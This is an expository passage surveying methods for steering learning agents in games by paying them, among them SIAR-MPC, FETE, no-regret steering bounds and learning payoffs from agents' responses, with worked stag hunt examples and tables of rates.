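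In a game with two actions, the two constraints leave very little to estimate. Let x be the probability that an agent hunts and A the advantage of hunting over gathering. Positive correlation means that ẋ is never negative when A is positive and never positive when A is negative, so the polynomial for ẋ must be zero wherever A changes sign and must contain A as a factor. At x = 0, the first constraint rules out a negative ẋ, and when A is negative the second rules out a positive one. The polynomial must then be zero there, so x is a factor too. The same reasoning at x = 1 gives the factor 1 − x. Every permitted polynomial therefore has the form

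ẋ = x(1 − x) · A · q,

where q is never negative. Replicator dynamics is the case in which q is a constant. If the designer allows no higher degree than replicator dynamics needs, the only unknown left is that constant, the agent's learning speed, and a few samples are plenty.

The constraints help only if the agents obey them. An agent that never stops exploring will sometimes move back toward the worse action, which breaks the second constraint. Gradient ascent moves toward higher payoff, but it stops abruptly when a probability reaches 0 or 1, and a polynomial can't reproduce this stop exactly.

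Canyakmaz and colleagues prove that for any continuously differentiable learning rule that meets the constraints, some polynomial follows it as closely as desired over a fixed period and nearly meets the constraints too. The theorem doesn't show that regression on four samples will find such a polynomial. The proof's bound on the error in the predicted path also grows exponentially with time. If the rule has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the bound after 8 units of time is about 24,000 times the model's largest error in velocity.

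The steering phase uses model predictive control, which avoids long forecasts. The designer uses the fitted model to plan payments over a short horizon, applies only the first, observes the agents' new policies and plans again. Each plan minimises the squared distance from the target, plus penalties for large payments and for sudden changes in payments. These penalties depend on the payments offered, whether or not the agents collect them. The designer can also add constraints to the plan. In matching pennies, for example, Canyakmaz and colleagues steered the agents to equilibrium while keeping them away from one corner of the policy space.

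### Results from a handful of samples

In the stag hunt used to test SIAR-MPC, two hunters earn 4 each, a lone hunter earns 1 and a gatherer always earns 3. As in the stag hunt used so far, the advantage of hunting is 3y − 2, where y is the other agent's probability of hunting. The agents follow replicator dynamics, and the designer can add up to 2 to their payoffs. The agents started with hunting probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3. With four samples, SIAR-MPC steered them to mutual hunting by about time 8. Without payments, they would have ended up gathering.

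Canyakmaz and colleagues compared their regression with two other ways of learning the model, each combined with the same kind of control. SINDYc fits a model with few terms and uses neither constraint. The physics-informed neural network (PINN) is a small network whose training penalizes violations of the constraints. The table gives the average distance between the agents' final probabilities and their targets.

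| Test | Samples | SIAR-MPC | PINN | SINDYc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, 100 starting points | 4 | 0.0002 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Matching pennies, 100 starting points | 50 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, 100 starting points | 11 | 0.003 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 50 random stag hunts | not stated | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| 50 random two-action zero-sum games | not stated | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

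PINN and SINDYc are weak baselines in the first test. Without steering, 73.6 percent of starting points in this stag hunt lead to gathering, so doing nothing would give an average error of about 0.74. PINN barely improved on that, and SINDYc did slightly worse. SIAR-MPC succeeded almost perfectly because replicator dynamics is a polynomial and the constraints had already narrowed the search to its form.

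Matching pennies is a fairer test of unknown dynamics because the agents follow log-barrier dynamics, whose formula is a ratio of polynomials that no polynomial matches exactly. SIAR-MPC steered one pair of agents to the equilibrium with six samples. But for the comparison over 100 starting points, Canyakmaz and colleagues gave all three methods 50 samples, and SIAR-MPC still missed the target probability of 0.5 by 0.1 on average. The evidence that a handful of samples is enough therefore comes mainly from agents whose learning rule is a polynomial.

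In the rock-paper-scissors game, replicator dynamics is chaotic, so tiny errors in the starting policies soon lead to very different paths. SIAR-MPC still brought the agents to the equilibrium, where each plays all three actions equally often, because the designer corrects its forecast at every step. The payoff changes in this game ranged from −1 to 1, so the designer could lower payoffs as well as raise them.

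Results were worse in the random stag hunts. The average error of 0.18 could mean that about nine of the 50 games ended in mutual gathering and the rest had no error, or that more games failed but only partially.

SIAR-MPC had the lowest reported cost in every test. In the stag hunt with 100 starting points, its cost was 50, compared with 1,090 for PINN and 1,270 for SINDYc. These figures can't be payments alone, because SINDYc's reported cost in rock-paper-scissors was 7 × 10³⁴, and payments there were between −1 and 1. They probably include other terms of the controller's objective, such as the forecast distance from the target. They aren't comparable with the steering costs that Huang and colleagues report.

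### How the two methods compare

| | FETE | SIAR-MPC |
|---|---|---|
| Games | Markov games | One-shot games |
| Assumption about the learning rule | On a finite list, with a simulator for each candidate | Smooth, and moves toward higher payoff |
| Probing | Trained to tell the candidates apart | Small random payments |
| Estimate | Most likely candidate | Best-fitting polynomial that meets the constraints |
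| Steering | Reinforcement learning on a simulator | Repeated short-term planning |

Each group regards its own approach as more general. Canyakmaz and colleagues point out that their method needs neither a list that contains the true rule nor simulators. Huang and colleagues reply that the regression is a special case of maximum likelihood in which the candidates are all permitted polynomials plus Gaussian noise. They are right about the estimate, but this candidate class is infinite, so the guarantees for finite lists don't automatically apply.

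The only published head-to-head test is the ten-agent experiment, in which a version with random probing stood in for the original SIAR-MPC. For this version, Huang and colleagues replaced the trained probing strategy with uniformly random payments and kept maximum likelihood and reinforcement learning for the rest. They explain that the games in the SIAR-MPC paper were too easy to explore for the probing strategy to matter, and that SIAR-MPC is so specialised in polynomial models and predictive control that they could not easily apply it to their own setting.

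The experiment therefore compares two ways of probing, and the trained one is clearly better for these agents. Random probing also ran for only 30 steps, though the earlier test had shown that it needs more than 300. Probing for 300 steps would still have left about 200 for steering, but the paper doesn't report results for that split.

SIAR-MPC also has no guarantee for the avaricious agents, because their learning rule isn't continuously differentiable. Their average learning rate has a kink at the threshold and appears to jump when they pass one half. The original method's small random payments would probably never reach the threshold, so the fitted model would represent every agent as ordinary. Nobody seems to have tried FETE on the games of Canyakmaz and colleagues. Its designer would need a list of candidate rules. FETE would probably do well if the list included replicator dynamics,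 but otherwise the designer would pick the least bad of several wrong rules.

Training the probing strategy makes sense when the designer can list the plausible learning rules and suspects that some agents respond strangely to large payments. If the game is small and the designer can assume little more than that agents prefer higher payoffs, the constrained regression is a better choice.

### Later work

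Most of the follow-up work has moved from unknown learning rules to unknown games, and some of it now probes and steers at the same time. In *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (2025), the designer steers a very large population of no-regret learners without knowing their rewards or how the state changes. It pays them to explore the parts of the game it is unsure about while moving them toward the target. The total deviation from the target grows sublinearly with time, as does the total paid beyond a baseline that keeps the target stable. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025), the designer recovers no-regret learners' payoffs from their responses to payments and signals.

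Control theorists have made similar progress on problems where equilibrium selection is not an issue. *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* proves that the designer's estimates of the agents' preferences converge to the true values, using a method that also learns and steers in a single loop. The designer's small changes to the incentives ensure that the data keep varying enough to be informative, which standard results assume.

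*Learning monotone game-theoretic linear MPC* (2026) keeps the two phases. It fits a model of several interacting controllers to their input and output data, then uses the model to choose better reference values for the controllers to follow. The fitted games are strongly monotone, which guarantees a single equilibrium. A stag hunt has three equilibria, so the method would have to change before it could move agents from one equilibrium to another.

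## Steering agents known only to have low regret

FETE and SIAR-MPC must estimate how the agents learn before steering them. Zhang and colleagues skip that step and assume that the designer knows the game and a function R(T) that bounds each agent's regret over T rounds, with payments counted. R(T) must grow more slowly than T, but agents whose regret stays within R(T) can behave in any way, including coordinating against the designer.

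### A small bonus and a larger compensation

Suppose payoffs in a one-shot game lie between 0 and 1, and the target is a pure Nash equilibrium. In each round, the designer pays an agent:

- α if every agent plays its target action
- 1 + α if the agent plays its target action and at least one other agent does not
- nothing if the agent does not play its target action

If all the other agents play their target actions, the agent can't gain by deviating because the target is an equilibrium, and the bonus makes the target action better by at least α. If another agent deviates, the target action earns at least 1 + α and any other action earns at most 1. The target action is therefore strictly dominant, by a margin of at least α. The idea of compensating an agent when others deviate comes from Monderer and Tennenholtz. The payments don't depend on the exact payoffs, so in a one-shot game the designer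 needs to know only the range of payoffs and that the target is an equilibrium.

Payoffs in the stag hunt run from 0 to 5, so the payments have to be five times as large. With α = 0.14, the designer pays 0.7 to each agent when both hunt and 5.7 to an agent that hunts alone. An agent's total reward is then:

| | Partner hunts | Partner gathers |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt** | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| **Gather** | 4 | 2 |

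As the agents learn to hunt, the designer rarely makes the large payment and usually pays only the bonus. The designer chooses a smaller bonus for a longer run, so the average payment is smaller too.

### From regret to a bound

The proof for one-shot games is short. Let δᵢ be the average probability with which agent i departs from its target action.

1. Each departure costs the agent at least α compared with always playing the target action. Its regret is therefore at least α · δᵢ · T, so δᵢ is at most R(T)/(αT).
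2. Adding this up over n agents, at least one of them departs in at most a fraction ε/α of rounds, where ε = nR(T)/T.
3. The directness gap is twice that fraction, so it is at most 2ε/α.
4. An agent receives compensation only when another agent departs, so its average payment is at most α + ε/α.
5. Setting α = √ε makes both bounds equal to 2√ε.

For two agents with regret equal to √T, ε is 2/√T. The bound is about 0.28 after 10,000 rounds and 0.028 after 100,000,000.

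The theorem itself defines ε as 4nR(T)/T, which doubles these figures to 0.57 and 0.057. The difference seems to come from how Zhang and colleagues measure regret. They divide it by P + 1, where P is the largest possible payment, so the reward an agent actually loses can be up to P + 1 times its stated regret. In this scheme P + 1 is at most 3, so a factor of 4 is enough. The smaller figures apply if √T is the regret before the division, and the larger ones if it is the regret after it.

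In the stag hunt, a directness gap of 0.28 after 10,000 rounds means that the agents fail to hunt together in at most 14 percent of rounds. The average payment is at most 1.4 per agent per round. When regret grows like √T, both bounds shrink like T^(−1/4), so halving them takes 16 times as many rounds. After 100 million rounds they fall to 1.4 percent and 0.14, but the bound on the total paid to each agent rises from about 14,000 to 14 million.

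A designer who knows the stag hunt's payoffs can do better, because each hunter would strictly lose by leaving mutual hunting. Suppose the designer pays 3 to a lone hunter and nothing otherwise. Hunting then beats gathering by exactly 1 whatever the partner does, so no bonus is necessary. Regret of √T on the 0-to-1 scale is 5√T here, which limits each agent to at most 500 rounds of gathering out of 10,000, or 50,000 out of 100,000,000. Rounds in which at least one agent gathers therefore make up at most 10 percent of the shorter run and 0.1 percent of the longer one. The average payment per agent is at most 0.15 in the shorter run and 0.0015 in the longer one. Both bounds shrink like T^(−1/2). The general rate is slower because it also covers equilibria at which an agent is indifferent between the target action and another one.

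### Why no fixed budget is enough

Even this cheaper scheme's total cost may grow with √T. Zhang and colleagues prove that no scheme can avoid such growth against every group of low-regret agents. Their example is a coordination game with a good equilibrium and a bad one, in which the designer has a total budget of M.

Suppose the designer has a budget of M. For the first M² rounds, the agents play any equilibrium of the game with that round's payments. After that, they play the bad equilibrium unless the current payments stop it from being an equilibrium, in which case they play something that makes the designer pay more than 1/2. This can happen at most 2M times before the budget runs out. The agents have positive regret only in those rounds, and a regret bound of 2√T allows this because at least M² rounds have already passed. With a budget of 100, the agents play the bad equilibrium in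 all but at most 10,200 rounds, however long the run is.

These agents are deliberately awkward, but low regret alone does not rule out agents that wait until the money is gone.

### Games with several stages

For games with more than one stage, Zhang and colleagues use the extensive form, which represents a game as a tree. An agent or chance moves at each nonterminal node, and each terminal node is a complete history of play with a payoff for every agent. Nodes that an agent can't tell apart form an information set, and the agent must behave the same way at all of them.

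Under full feedback, the designer sees each agent's whole strategy, including what it would have done at nodes that play never reached. The payment then has three parts:

- a bonus proportional to α for following the target
- the difference between what the agent's strategy would have earned if all the others had followed the target and what it earned against their actual strategies
- a correction, the same for every strategy the agent could have chosen, that keeps the payment from being negative

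The second part makes each agent learn as if the others were already at the target. In the stag hunt, the second and third parts add up to a payment of 3 to an agent that hunts while its partner gathers, and nothing otherwise, which is the cheaper scheme above.

No payment exceeds 3 on the 0-to-1 scale. The bound on the gap and the average payment is 3|Z|√ε, where |Z| is the number of terminal nodes and ε is again 4nR(T)/T. The rate is T^(−1/4), as in one-shot games, but the constant can be enormous. With two agents, regret of √T and 100 terminal nodes, the bound falls to 0.1 after about 5 × 10¹⁵ rounds. Zhang and colleagues did not try to optimise their constants, so far fewer rounds may be enough.

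### When the designer sees only the moves

Under trajectory feedback, the designer sees the terminal node that play reached and can base payments only on that. Zhang and colleagues prove that no constant cap on payments is enough to steer the agents in every game, even if they have no regret at all.

Their example is a stag hunt with n agents. In each round, either one agent acts alone or there is a group hunt, with all n + 1 possibilities equally likely. An agent that acts alone earns 1/2 by gathering and nothing by hunting. In a group hunt, the agents choose in turn, starting with a random one. Everyone earns 1 if all of them hunt, but if anyone gathers, the round ends and nobody earns anything. No agent can tell which situation it is in.

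Suppose everyone currently gathers and the designer wants one agent to start hunting. It can make hunting more attractive in two places:

- It can pay the agent for hunting when it acts alone. This situation is just as common after everyone has learned to hunt, so the payments never fade.
- It can pay the agent for opening a group hunt when the next agent gathers. Such payments disappear once everyone hunts, but the opportunity arises in only one round out of n(n + 1). The payment has to exceed n/2 to outweigh what the agent earns by gathering.

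A designer that can pay at most 8 therefore fails in a game with 32 agents, where the second kind of payment would have to exceed 16.

The solution is to let the cap grow with the length of the run. If every agent follows the target along the path of play, the designer pays each one α. If any agent departs from it, the designer pays a large amount P to each agent that did not. A large P gives each agent a strong reason to stay on the target path in case another leaves it. These payments can't make the target dominant, because an agent's best choice may still depend on whether the others follow the target. But Zhang and colleagues show that, with the right α and P, the payments are enough to bring all the agents to the target.

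The theorem sets ε = R(T)/T, α = 4|Z|^(1/2)ε^(1/4) and P = 2|Z|^(1/2)ε^(−1/4). It bounds the directness gap by 2ε^(1/2) and the average payment by 8|Z|^(1/2)ε^(1/4). If regret grows like √T, the gap shrinks like T^(−1/4) and the average payment like T^(−1/8), while P must grow like T^(1/8). Zhang and colleagues' summary table lists the rate as T^(−1/8), the slower of the two. Yorulmaz and Başar list it as T^(−1/4) because their table compares only the gap.

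The theorem also requires α to be at most 1, which takes about 6.6 trillion rounds when the game has 100 terminal nodes and regret is √T. At that point the gap is at most 0.00125, but the bound on the average payment is still twice the highest payoff in the game. The designer must also be able to pay 800 times that payoff in a single round. Halving the bound on the average payment takes 256 times as many rounds.

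### Mixed targets and advice

The schemes described so far steer agents to a pure equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues show that payments alone may not be enough to steer them to a mixed one. In their example, two agents each choose A or B, and both earn 1 if they match and −1 if they don't. The designer wants them to earn as little as possible. This would be the best outcome for the group if there were a third agent that lost heavily whenever the other two matched. The worst equilibrium for the two agents is the mixed one, where each chooses A or B with equal probability.

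Suppose that in each round the agents play a pure equilibrium of the game with that round's payments, if there is one. If they match, the designer fails in that round. If they mismatch, the designer must be paying each of them at least 2, since either could otherwise gain by switching. If there is no pure equilibrium, the designer must be offering large payments at the mismatched outcomes, and the agents sometimes reach them. In every case the designer either misses its goal or pays an amount that doesn't shrink, and the agents never have regret.

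The designer can solve this problem with advice, by tossing the coins itself and privately recommending an action to each agent. Following the recommendation is then a pure strategy, so the designer can use the same payments to steer agents toward it. This works for mixed Nash equilibria, correlated equilibria and the broader class of Bayes-correlated equilibria, in which the designer may know more about the state of the game than the agents do. The rates stay the same, but the game tree has to include the recommendations. To limit the tree's size, the designer stops giving advice once two agents have disobeyed. Even so, a game with 100 terminal nodes could grow to as many as a million.

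Even with advice, the target has to be an equilibrium. *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues, 2025) studies two agents that decide whether to invest without knowing if conditions are good or bad. The designer knows the conditions and sends a public signal about them. In some versions of the game, signals can't get both agents to invest, even when combined with payments whose average shrinks to zero, so the designer must pay at least a constant amount per round.

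Signals can still speed up learning. Yorulmaz and colleagues add a round of signalling before the repeated game to give the agents a better starting point. If this raises the initial probability of the better of two actions from 0.5 to 0.9, their bound on the directness gap falls by about 28 percent at 95 percent confidence.

### Finding the target while steering

Computing the best equilibrium in advance can take a lot of computation, so Zhang and colleagues also let the designer search for it during the run. The designer chooses recommendations with its own no-regret algorithm, which earns reward when obedience would serve the designer's objective and loses reward when the agents could gain by disobeying. Over time, the algorithm moves toward the best recommendations that the agents have no reason to disobey.

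Under full feedback, the bounds on the average payment, the directness gap and the shortfall from the best equilibrium all shrink like T^(−1/6), so halving them takes 64 times as many rounds. The bounds contain a constant that depends on the game, and the designer doesn't know it in advance, so it can't use the theorem to work out how many rounds it needs. The method also works if the agents can use only some of their strategies and the designer doesn't know which ones.

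The table gives the rates for agents whose regret grows like √T.

| Game and feedback | Target | Directness gap | Average payment | Cap per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot, or full feedback | Fixed | T^(−1/4) | T^(−1/4) | Constant |
| Several stages, only moves seen | Fixed | T^(−1/4) | T^(−1/8) | Grows like T^(1/8) |
| One-shot, or full feedback | Found while steering | T^(−1/6) | T^(−1/6) | Constant |

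Zhang and colleagues left open whether a designer that sees only moves can find the target while steering in a game with several stages. Yorulmaz and Başar have since shown that it can if the agents have low regret within each announced context.

### Experiments in benchmark games

Zhang and colleagues tested the scheme for trajectory feedback on four games:

- **Kuhn poker:** a very small poker game, here with three players.
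- **Sheriff:** a smuggler decides whether to load an illegal item and offers bribes, and a sheriff decides whether to inspect the cargo.
- **Battleship:** two players place ships on 2-by-2 grids and fire at each other's ships.
- **Ridesharing:** two drivers compete to serve requests on a road network.

The agents learned with CFR+, a no-regret algorithm that researchers often use to solve poker games. The designer computed the best equilibrium in advance, let the agents play ten rounds without payments, and then began steering. For each game, Zhang and colleagues tried several types of equilibrium and four sizes of P.

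The agents reached the best value of the designer's objective in every game. In most cases a P of 8 or less was enough to bring them to the exact equilibrium in a finite number of rounds. A larger P made them converge faster but cost more.

These results are much better than the theorem suggests, but they come from a different version of the scheme. Zhang and colleagues found the theorem's values for α and P too extreme to use, so they kept P constant and adjusted α based on how far the agents still were from the target. No theorem covers this version, and the impossibility result shows that a constant P must fail in some games. The agents were also far more cooperative than the ones in the proofs, since CFR+ is not built to exploit the designer. The Kuhn poker results provide little evidence about Pareto improvement, because the game is zero-sum and the objective was the first player's payoff.

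Zhang and colleagues also steered agents in a two-player version of the sequential stag hunt. Some of these agents used EXP3 with 5 percent exploration. EXP3 learns only from the rewards of the actions it takes. The designer paid no bonus in this test, only compensation.

### Writing a Markov game as a tree

The theorems of Zhang and colleagues cover extensive-form games, whereas Huang and colleagues study Markov games. A designer can turn any finite Markov game with a fixed number of steps into a tree:

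1. The root is the starting state.
2. The agents' simultaneous moves become consecutive ones. The second agent's nodes form a single information set, so it can't see what the first agent chose.
3. After all the agents have moved, a chance node picks the next state using the game's transition probabilities.
4. The tree repeats this for every step. Each terminal node is a full history, and its payoff is the sum of the rewards along the way, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

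*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* explains that reinforcement learning describes hidden information with an observation rule that acts on the state, while game theory does so by grouping the nodes of a tree. The conversion also works in the other direction. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) treats extensive-form games as partially observable Markov games that have a tree structure and agents that remember everything they have seen.

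The designer has to cut off a discounted game that has no last step. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (2022) uses a horizon of log(1/ε)/(1 − γ) steps, after which the remaining rewards carry at most a fraction ε of the total weight. With a discount factor γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this is about 46 steps.

The tree's main drawback is its size. A Markov game has one copy of each state per time step, but a tree has a separate node for every way of reaching that state. Ten rounds of the stag hunt produce 4¹⁰ terminal nodes, about a million, and 46 rounds produce about 5 × 10²⁷. A game with three agents, three actions each, three states and ten steps has about 4 × 10¹⁸ terminal nodes, although the agents' policies can be described with only 180 numbers. Since the bounds for games with several stages contain |Z|, the number of terminal nodes, they give no useful guarantee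 for a game of this size.

The tree also changes what low regret means. Zhang and colleagues measure each agent's regret against its best fixed strategy in hindsight. They assume that agents remember all their past observations and moves, so this strategy may use that memory. An agent whose policy depends only on the current state and time step may be unable to do as well.

*Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (Foster, Golowich and Kakade, 2023) points out that one can also treat a Markov game as a large one-shot game in which each action is a whole policy. In the three-agent example, each agent would have about 200 trillion deterministic policies, too many for a standard no-regret algorithm to track.

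Foster and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can give every agent vanishing average regret in all Markov games, even with only three agents and full knowledge of the game. If the agents don't know the game, the number of episodes they need can grow exponentially with the number of agents.

*Regret Minimization and Convergence to Equilibria in General-sum Markov Games* (2022) achieves vanishing average regret only against policies that ignore history, and only if all the agents use the paper's algorithm. For an agent facing arbitrary opponents in a game with unknown transitions, the paper cites a lower bound on regret that grows like the smaller of √(2ᴴT) and T, where H is the number of steps per episode and T is the number of episodes. In a game of 20 steps, average regret may therefore not start to fall until after about a million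 episodes.

These results concern games without steering payments. Under full feedback, the designer's payments make the target dominant, and an agent incurs no further regret once it finds the target. Low regret may therefore be easier to achieve in the steered game than in the original. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (2026) still describes the link between independent learning and equilibrium as much less well understood in Markov games than in one-shot games.

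### Low regret or a Markovian rule

Huang and colleagues consider their results complementary to those of Zhang and colleagues rather than directly comparable, but the stag hunt shows how much money a designer can save by knowing the learning rule. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that both agents start out hunting with probability 0.3 and follow natural policy gradient with a learning rate of 0.01. A standing offer of 3 to lone hunters, which requires no knowledge of the rule, raises that probability to 0.98 in 500 steps at a cost of about 410. The best plan in the earlier comparison, which used the rule, raised it to 0.95 for 175, less than half as much.

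The standing offer is safer if the designer is wrong about the agents. Suppose the steady plan is designed for a learning rate of 0.01, keeping the advantage of hunting at 0.61, but the true rate is 0.005. The agents then reach only 0.663 by step 500, just below the threshold of 2/3, so they go back to gathering when the payments stop. With the standing offer, they reach 0.84 for about 650 in payments and continue toward hunting without further payments.

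Low regret alone would not guarantee even that. With regret of √T, each agent could gather in up to 112 of the 500 rounds, and those could be the last 112. The standing offer succeeds by the deadline here because natural policy gradient moves steadily toward the better action. The worst-case theorem covers many more agents, but it limits only how often they depart from the target, so the departures could still come late.

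In games with several stages, the directness gap also fails to capture what agents would do in situations that don't arise, because it measures how often play reaches each terminal node. Suppose the designer steers two agents toward grim trigger in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If both always cooperate, the gap is zero, even if neither has learned to punish a defection. Once the payments stop, an agent that tries defecting may learn that this earns it more. Huang and colleagues can avoid this problem by choosing a goal function that scores the whole final policy, including the response to a defection.

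The two groups also disagree about which assumption is more realistic. Zhang and colleagues call low regret a fairly mild assumption because many standard algorithms satisfy it. Huang and colleagues object that achieving low regret usually requires using the entire history carefully, which people with limited attention may not manage. They cite evidence that models based only on the most recent experience fit behaviour well in some situations. They also say their Markovian class includes popular policy-gradient methods that the no-regret assumption excludes.

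An agent's current policy can summarise its past, which weakens the objection about memory. In a one-shot game, natural policy gradient with exact advantages is the same rule as multiplicative weights. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* bounds this rule's regret by √(T log m) for m actions over T rounds, if the learning rate is suited to T.

With a badly chosen learning rate, the same rule can have high regret. For example, an agent in matching pennies may start at 50–50 with a learning rate of 10, as in the experiment by Huang and colleagues. After one round, it is almost certain to play the action that would have won that round. An opponent who knows this can beat it in every second round and break even on average in the others. The agent then loses an average of 1/2 per round, while always playing heads would have broken even, so its average regret does not go to zero.

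An agent can be easy to steer even if it doesn't have low regret against every opponent. The proof needs low regret only against the opponents and payments that the agent meets, and the agent is unlikely to make many mistakes when payments make its target action dominant. For example, an agent that considers only the last round would start hunting in the second round of the steered stag hunt, although a clever opponent could exploit it in matching pennies.

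Permanent exploration is a more common problem. Suppose two agents have learned to hunt but still choose at random 5 percent of the time. Each gathers in 2.5 percent of rounds, so they fail to hunt together in about 5 percent. If the designer keeps offering 3 to lone hunters, it pays each agent an average of about 0.07 per round. Neither the directness gap nor the average payment tends to zero, although the agents are as close to the target as their exploration allows.

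## Steering when the agents' payoffs are also unknown

The standing offer of 3 to lone hunters works because the designer knows how much gathering pays. A designer who doesn't know this can try to infer the payoffs from how the agents respond to payments. But past payments still affect what learning agents do now, so the designer can't rely on binary search, which raises the payment for an action if the agent avoids it, lowers it if the agent chooses it, and closes in on the point where the agent switches.

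### Why binary search fails

Suppose action A is worth 0.7 to an agent and action B is worth 0.4, and the designer wants to estimate the gap of 0.3. The designer pays the agent 0.5 per round for choosing B for 1,000 rounds, then lowers the payment to 0.1. In the first 1,000 rounds, B earns 0.2 more per round than A, which gives it a lead of 200. A then earns 0.2 more per round than B, so it needs another 1,000 rounds to catch up. Multiplicative weights favours the action with the highest total reward so far, so an agent that follows this rule keeps choosing B, and the designer wrongly concludes that the gap is below 0.1. Low regret doesn't prevent this error, because an agent that chose B in all 2,000 rounds would earn 1,400, the same as from always choosing A.

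Agents that adapt quickly cause a different problem. An agent that switched from B to A as soon as the payment fell would earn 1,600, so its regret would be −200. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* points out that nobody can predict what an agent with negative regret will do next, because it can make many mistakes before it reaches its regret bound. This agent could choose the worse action for the next 1,000 rounds and still have no regret.

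### A zero-sum game against the agent

The method in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* adjusts the payments slightly after every round, as if the designer were playing a zero-sum game against the agent. The agent tries to maximize its total reward (payoff plus payment), and the designer tries to minimize it. With m actions, the payments must each lie between 0 and 2 and add up to m, so the designer can't pay nothing.

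The designer does best by making all the actions equally good for the agent. In the example, it would pay 0.85 for A and 1.15 for B, so that both earn the agent 1.55. Any other split makes one action worth more than 1.55, and the agent can choose that one. At equilibrium, the payment for each action is therefore a constant minus the action's payoff, and the two payments differ by the payoff gap of 0.3.

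The designer can find these payments without knowing the payoffs. After each round it sets

pₜ₊₁ = Π(pₜ − η xₜ),

where pₜ is the list of payments, xₜ gives the probability with which the agent chose each action, η is √(m/T) for a run of T rounds, and Π picks the closest permitted payments. Payments fall for the actions the agent favours and rise for the others. This update is itself a no-regret algorithm, and when two no-regret learners play a zero-sum game, their average strategies approach an equilibrium. The designer therefore uses its average payments as the estimate.

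Suppose the agent in the example follows multiplicative weights for 10,000 rounds, with a learning rate suited to that length. The difference between the two payments swings widely around 0.3 throughout the run, and each full swing takes about 800 rounds. But its average over the whole run is within about 0.005 of 0.3. The error in the average is A's total lead over B, payments included, divided by the number of rounds. This lead stays small because the agent and the designer keep reacting to each other.

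The same reasoning covers every agent whose regret is at most C√T, whatever its learning rule. Reaching an error of ε takes a number of rounds at most proportional to (m³ + C²m²)/ε², so halving ε quadruples this bound. The designer also pays about 1 per round, which is more than either action is worth to the agent. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* proves that in some games the total payment must grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so no general method can avoid this expense.

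### Why the designer learns only differences

An agent's behaviour depends on how its actions compare with one another, so the designer can't detect anything that raises or lowers all of them equally. In the stag hunt, suppose each player loses 4 whenever its partner hunts, whatever the player does itself. The payoffs become:

| | Hunt | Gather |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Gather** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

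Hunting is still better by 1 against a hunter and worse by 2 against a gatherer, so learners would behave as before. But mutual gathering is now the better equilibrium for both. A designer that learns only these payoff differences can therefore find every Nash equilibrium of the stag hunt, but not which one the agents would prefer. To aim for a Pareto-optimal equilibrium, it needs other evidence of how well off the agents are. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* and Yorulmaz and Başar both avoid this problem by giving the designer its own objective, which it knows from the start.

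### Signals that separate the agents

With several agents, each one's payoffs depend on what the others do, and the others are learning too, so the designer studies one agent at a time. The designer sends every other agent a signal that names an action, and pays 2 for obeying. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so obeying is always better by at least 1. The agent under study receives a special signal, and the designer adjusts its payments as in the single-agent method. In the stag hunt this takes four phases, because the designer studies each player once while the partner hunts and once while the partner gathers.

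The signals also limit the effect of an agent's earlier play. Without them, an agent could build up a large negative regret while the designer was studying another agent, then behave arbitrarily when the designer began studying it. The method therefore assumes that each agent's regret is at most C√T for each signal separately, which an agent can achieve by running a separate no-regret algorithm for each signal.

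For n agents with up to m actions each and M joint actions, the proof bounds the number of rounds by a constant times (nm³M³ + n⁴m⁴M²C²)/ε². With three agents, three actions each and C = 1, the bound is about 6.4 million/ε² times that constant.

No method can avoid the dependence on 1/ε². At least C²/(4ε²) rounds are necessary because an agent can use half of its permitted regret to act as if its payoffs were slightly different, and the designer can't tell that agent from one whose payoffs really are different. The number of rounds must also grow almost in proportion to nM, because each round may reveal only one joint action.

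### How much a paying designer can achieve

After estimating the payoffs, the designer can look for the best outcome to steer toward. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* allows the designer to keep paying forever if the result is worth the money. The designer aims for the correlated equilibrium with payments that maximises its own benefit minus the payments. Such an equilibrium consists of a distribution of private recommendations and payments under which no agent expects to gain by disobeying.

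In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, for example, sustaining mutual cooperation costs 4 per round. A designer who values it at 6 should pay, for a net gain of 2 per round, while one who values it at 3 should leave the players alone. If the designer pays nothing at the target, these equilibria are exactly the ordinary correlated equilibria.

After the learning phase, the designer computes the best target for the estimated game with a linear program. It then adds a little more than 2ε to each payment for obedience to offset errors in the estimated gain from disobeying. The designer's average value per round falls short of the optimum by an amount that shrinks like T^(−1/4). Even a designer who knows the payoffs can't guarantee beating the optimum by more than a term of order T^(−1/2) against every group of low-regret agents. Not knowing the payoffs therefore doesn't lower the designer's average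 value in the long run, although the learning phase may be very long.

### Learning from moves in games with several stages

Yorulmaz and Başar return to binary search and deal with the agents' memory by using contexts, which are labels that the designer announces before play. They assume that an agent starts learning afresh whenever it sees a new label.

In the two-action example, the designer knows that the gap is between 0 and 1. It tests payments of 0.25 and 0.75 for B, each under a new context. If regret is at most the square root of the number of rounds, each test takes 256 rounds. The designer treats a payment as large enough if the agent chooses B in at least three quarters of the rounds, and as too small if the agent chooses B in at most a quarter of them. It draws no conclusion from results in between.

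At a payment of 0.75, B is ahead by 0.45, so a regret limit of 16 allows at most 35 rounds of A. At 0.25, A is ahead by 0.05, and the agent could choose B in all 256 rounds with a regret of 12.8, which is under the limit. The designer therefore treats each verdict as accurate only to within 0.083. If the agent always chose B, the new range would be 0 to 0.33, which still contains the true gap. The two payments are far enough apart that at least one test always gives a verdict, and the range shrinks by at least a sixth each time.

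With several agents, the designer again pays all but one of them to keep their actions fixed. The number of rounds is at most a constant times Mn³C²/ε², which equals 729/ε² for the three agents above. The constant is large. In a stag hunt with C = 1, each of the first two tests lasts 9,216 rounds, and a test that starts from a range of width 0.1 lasts 921,600.

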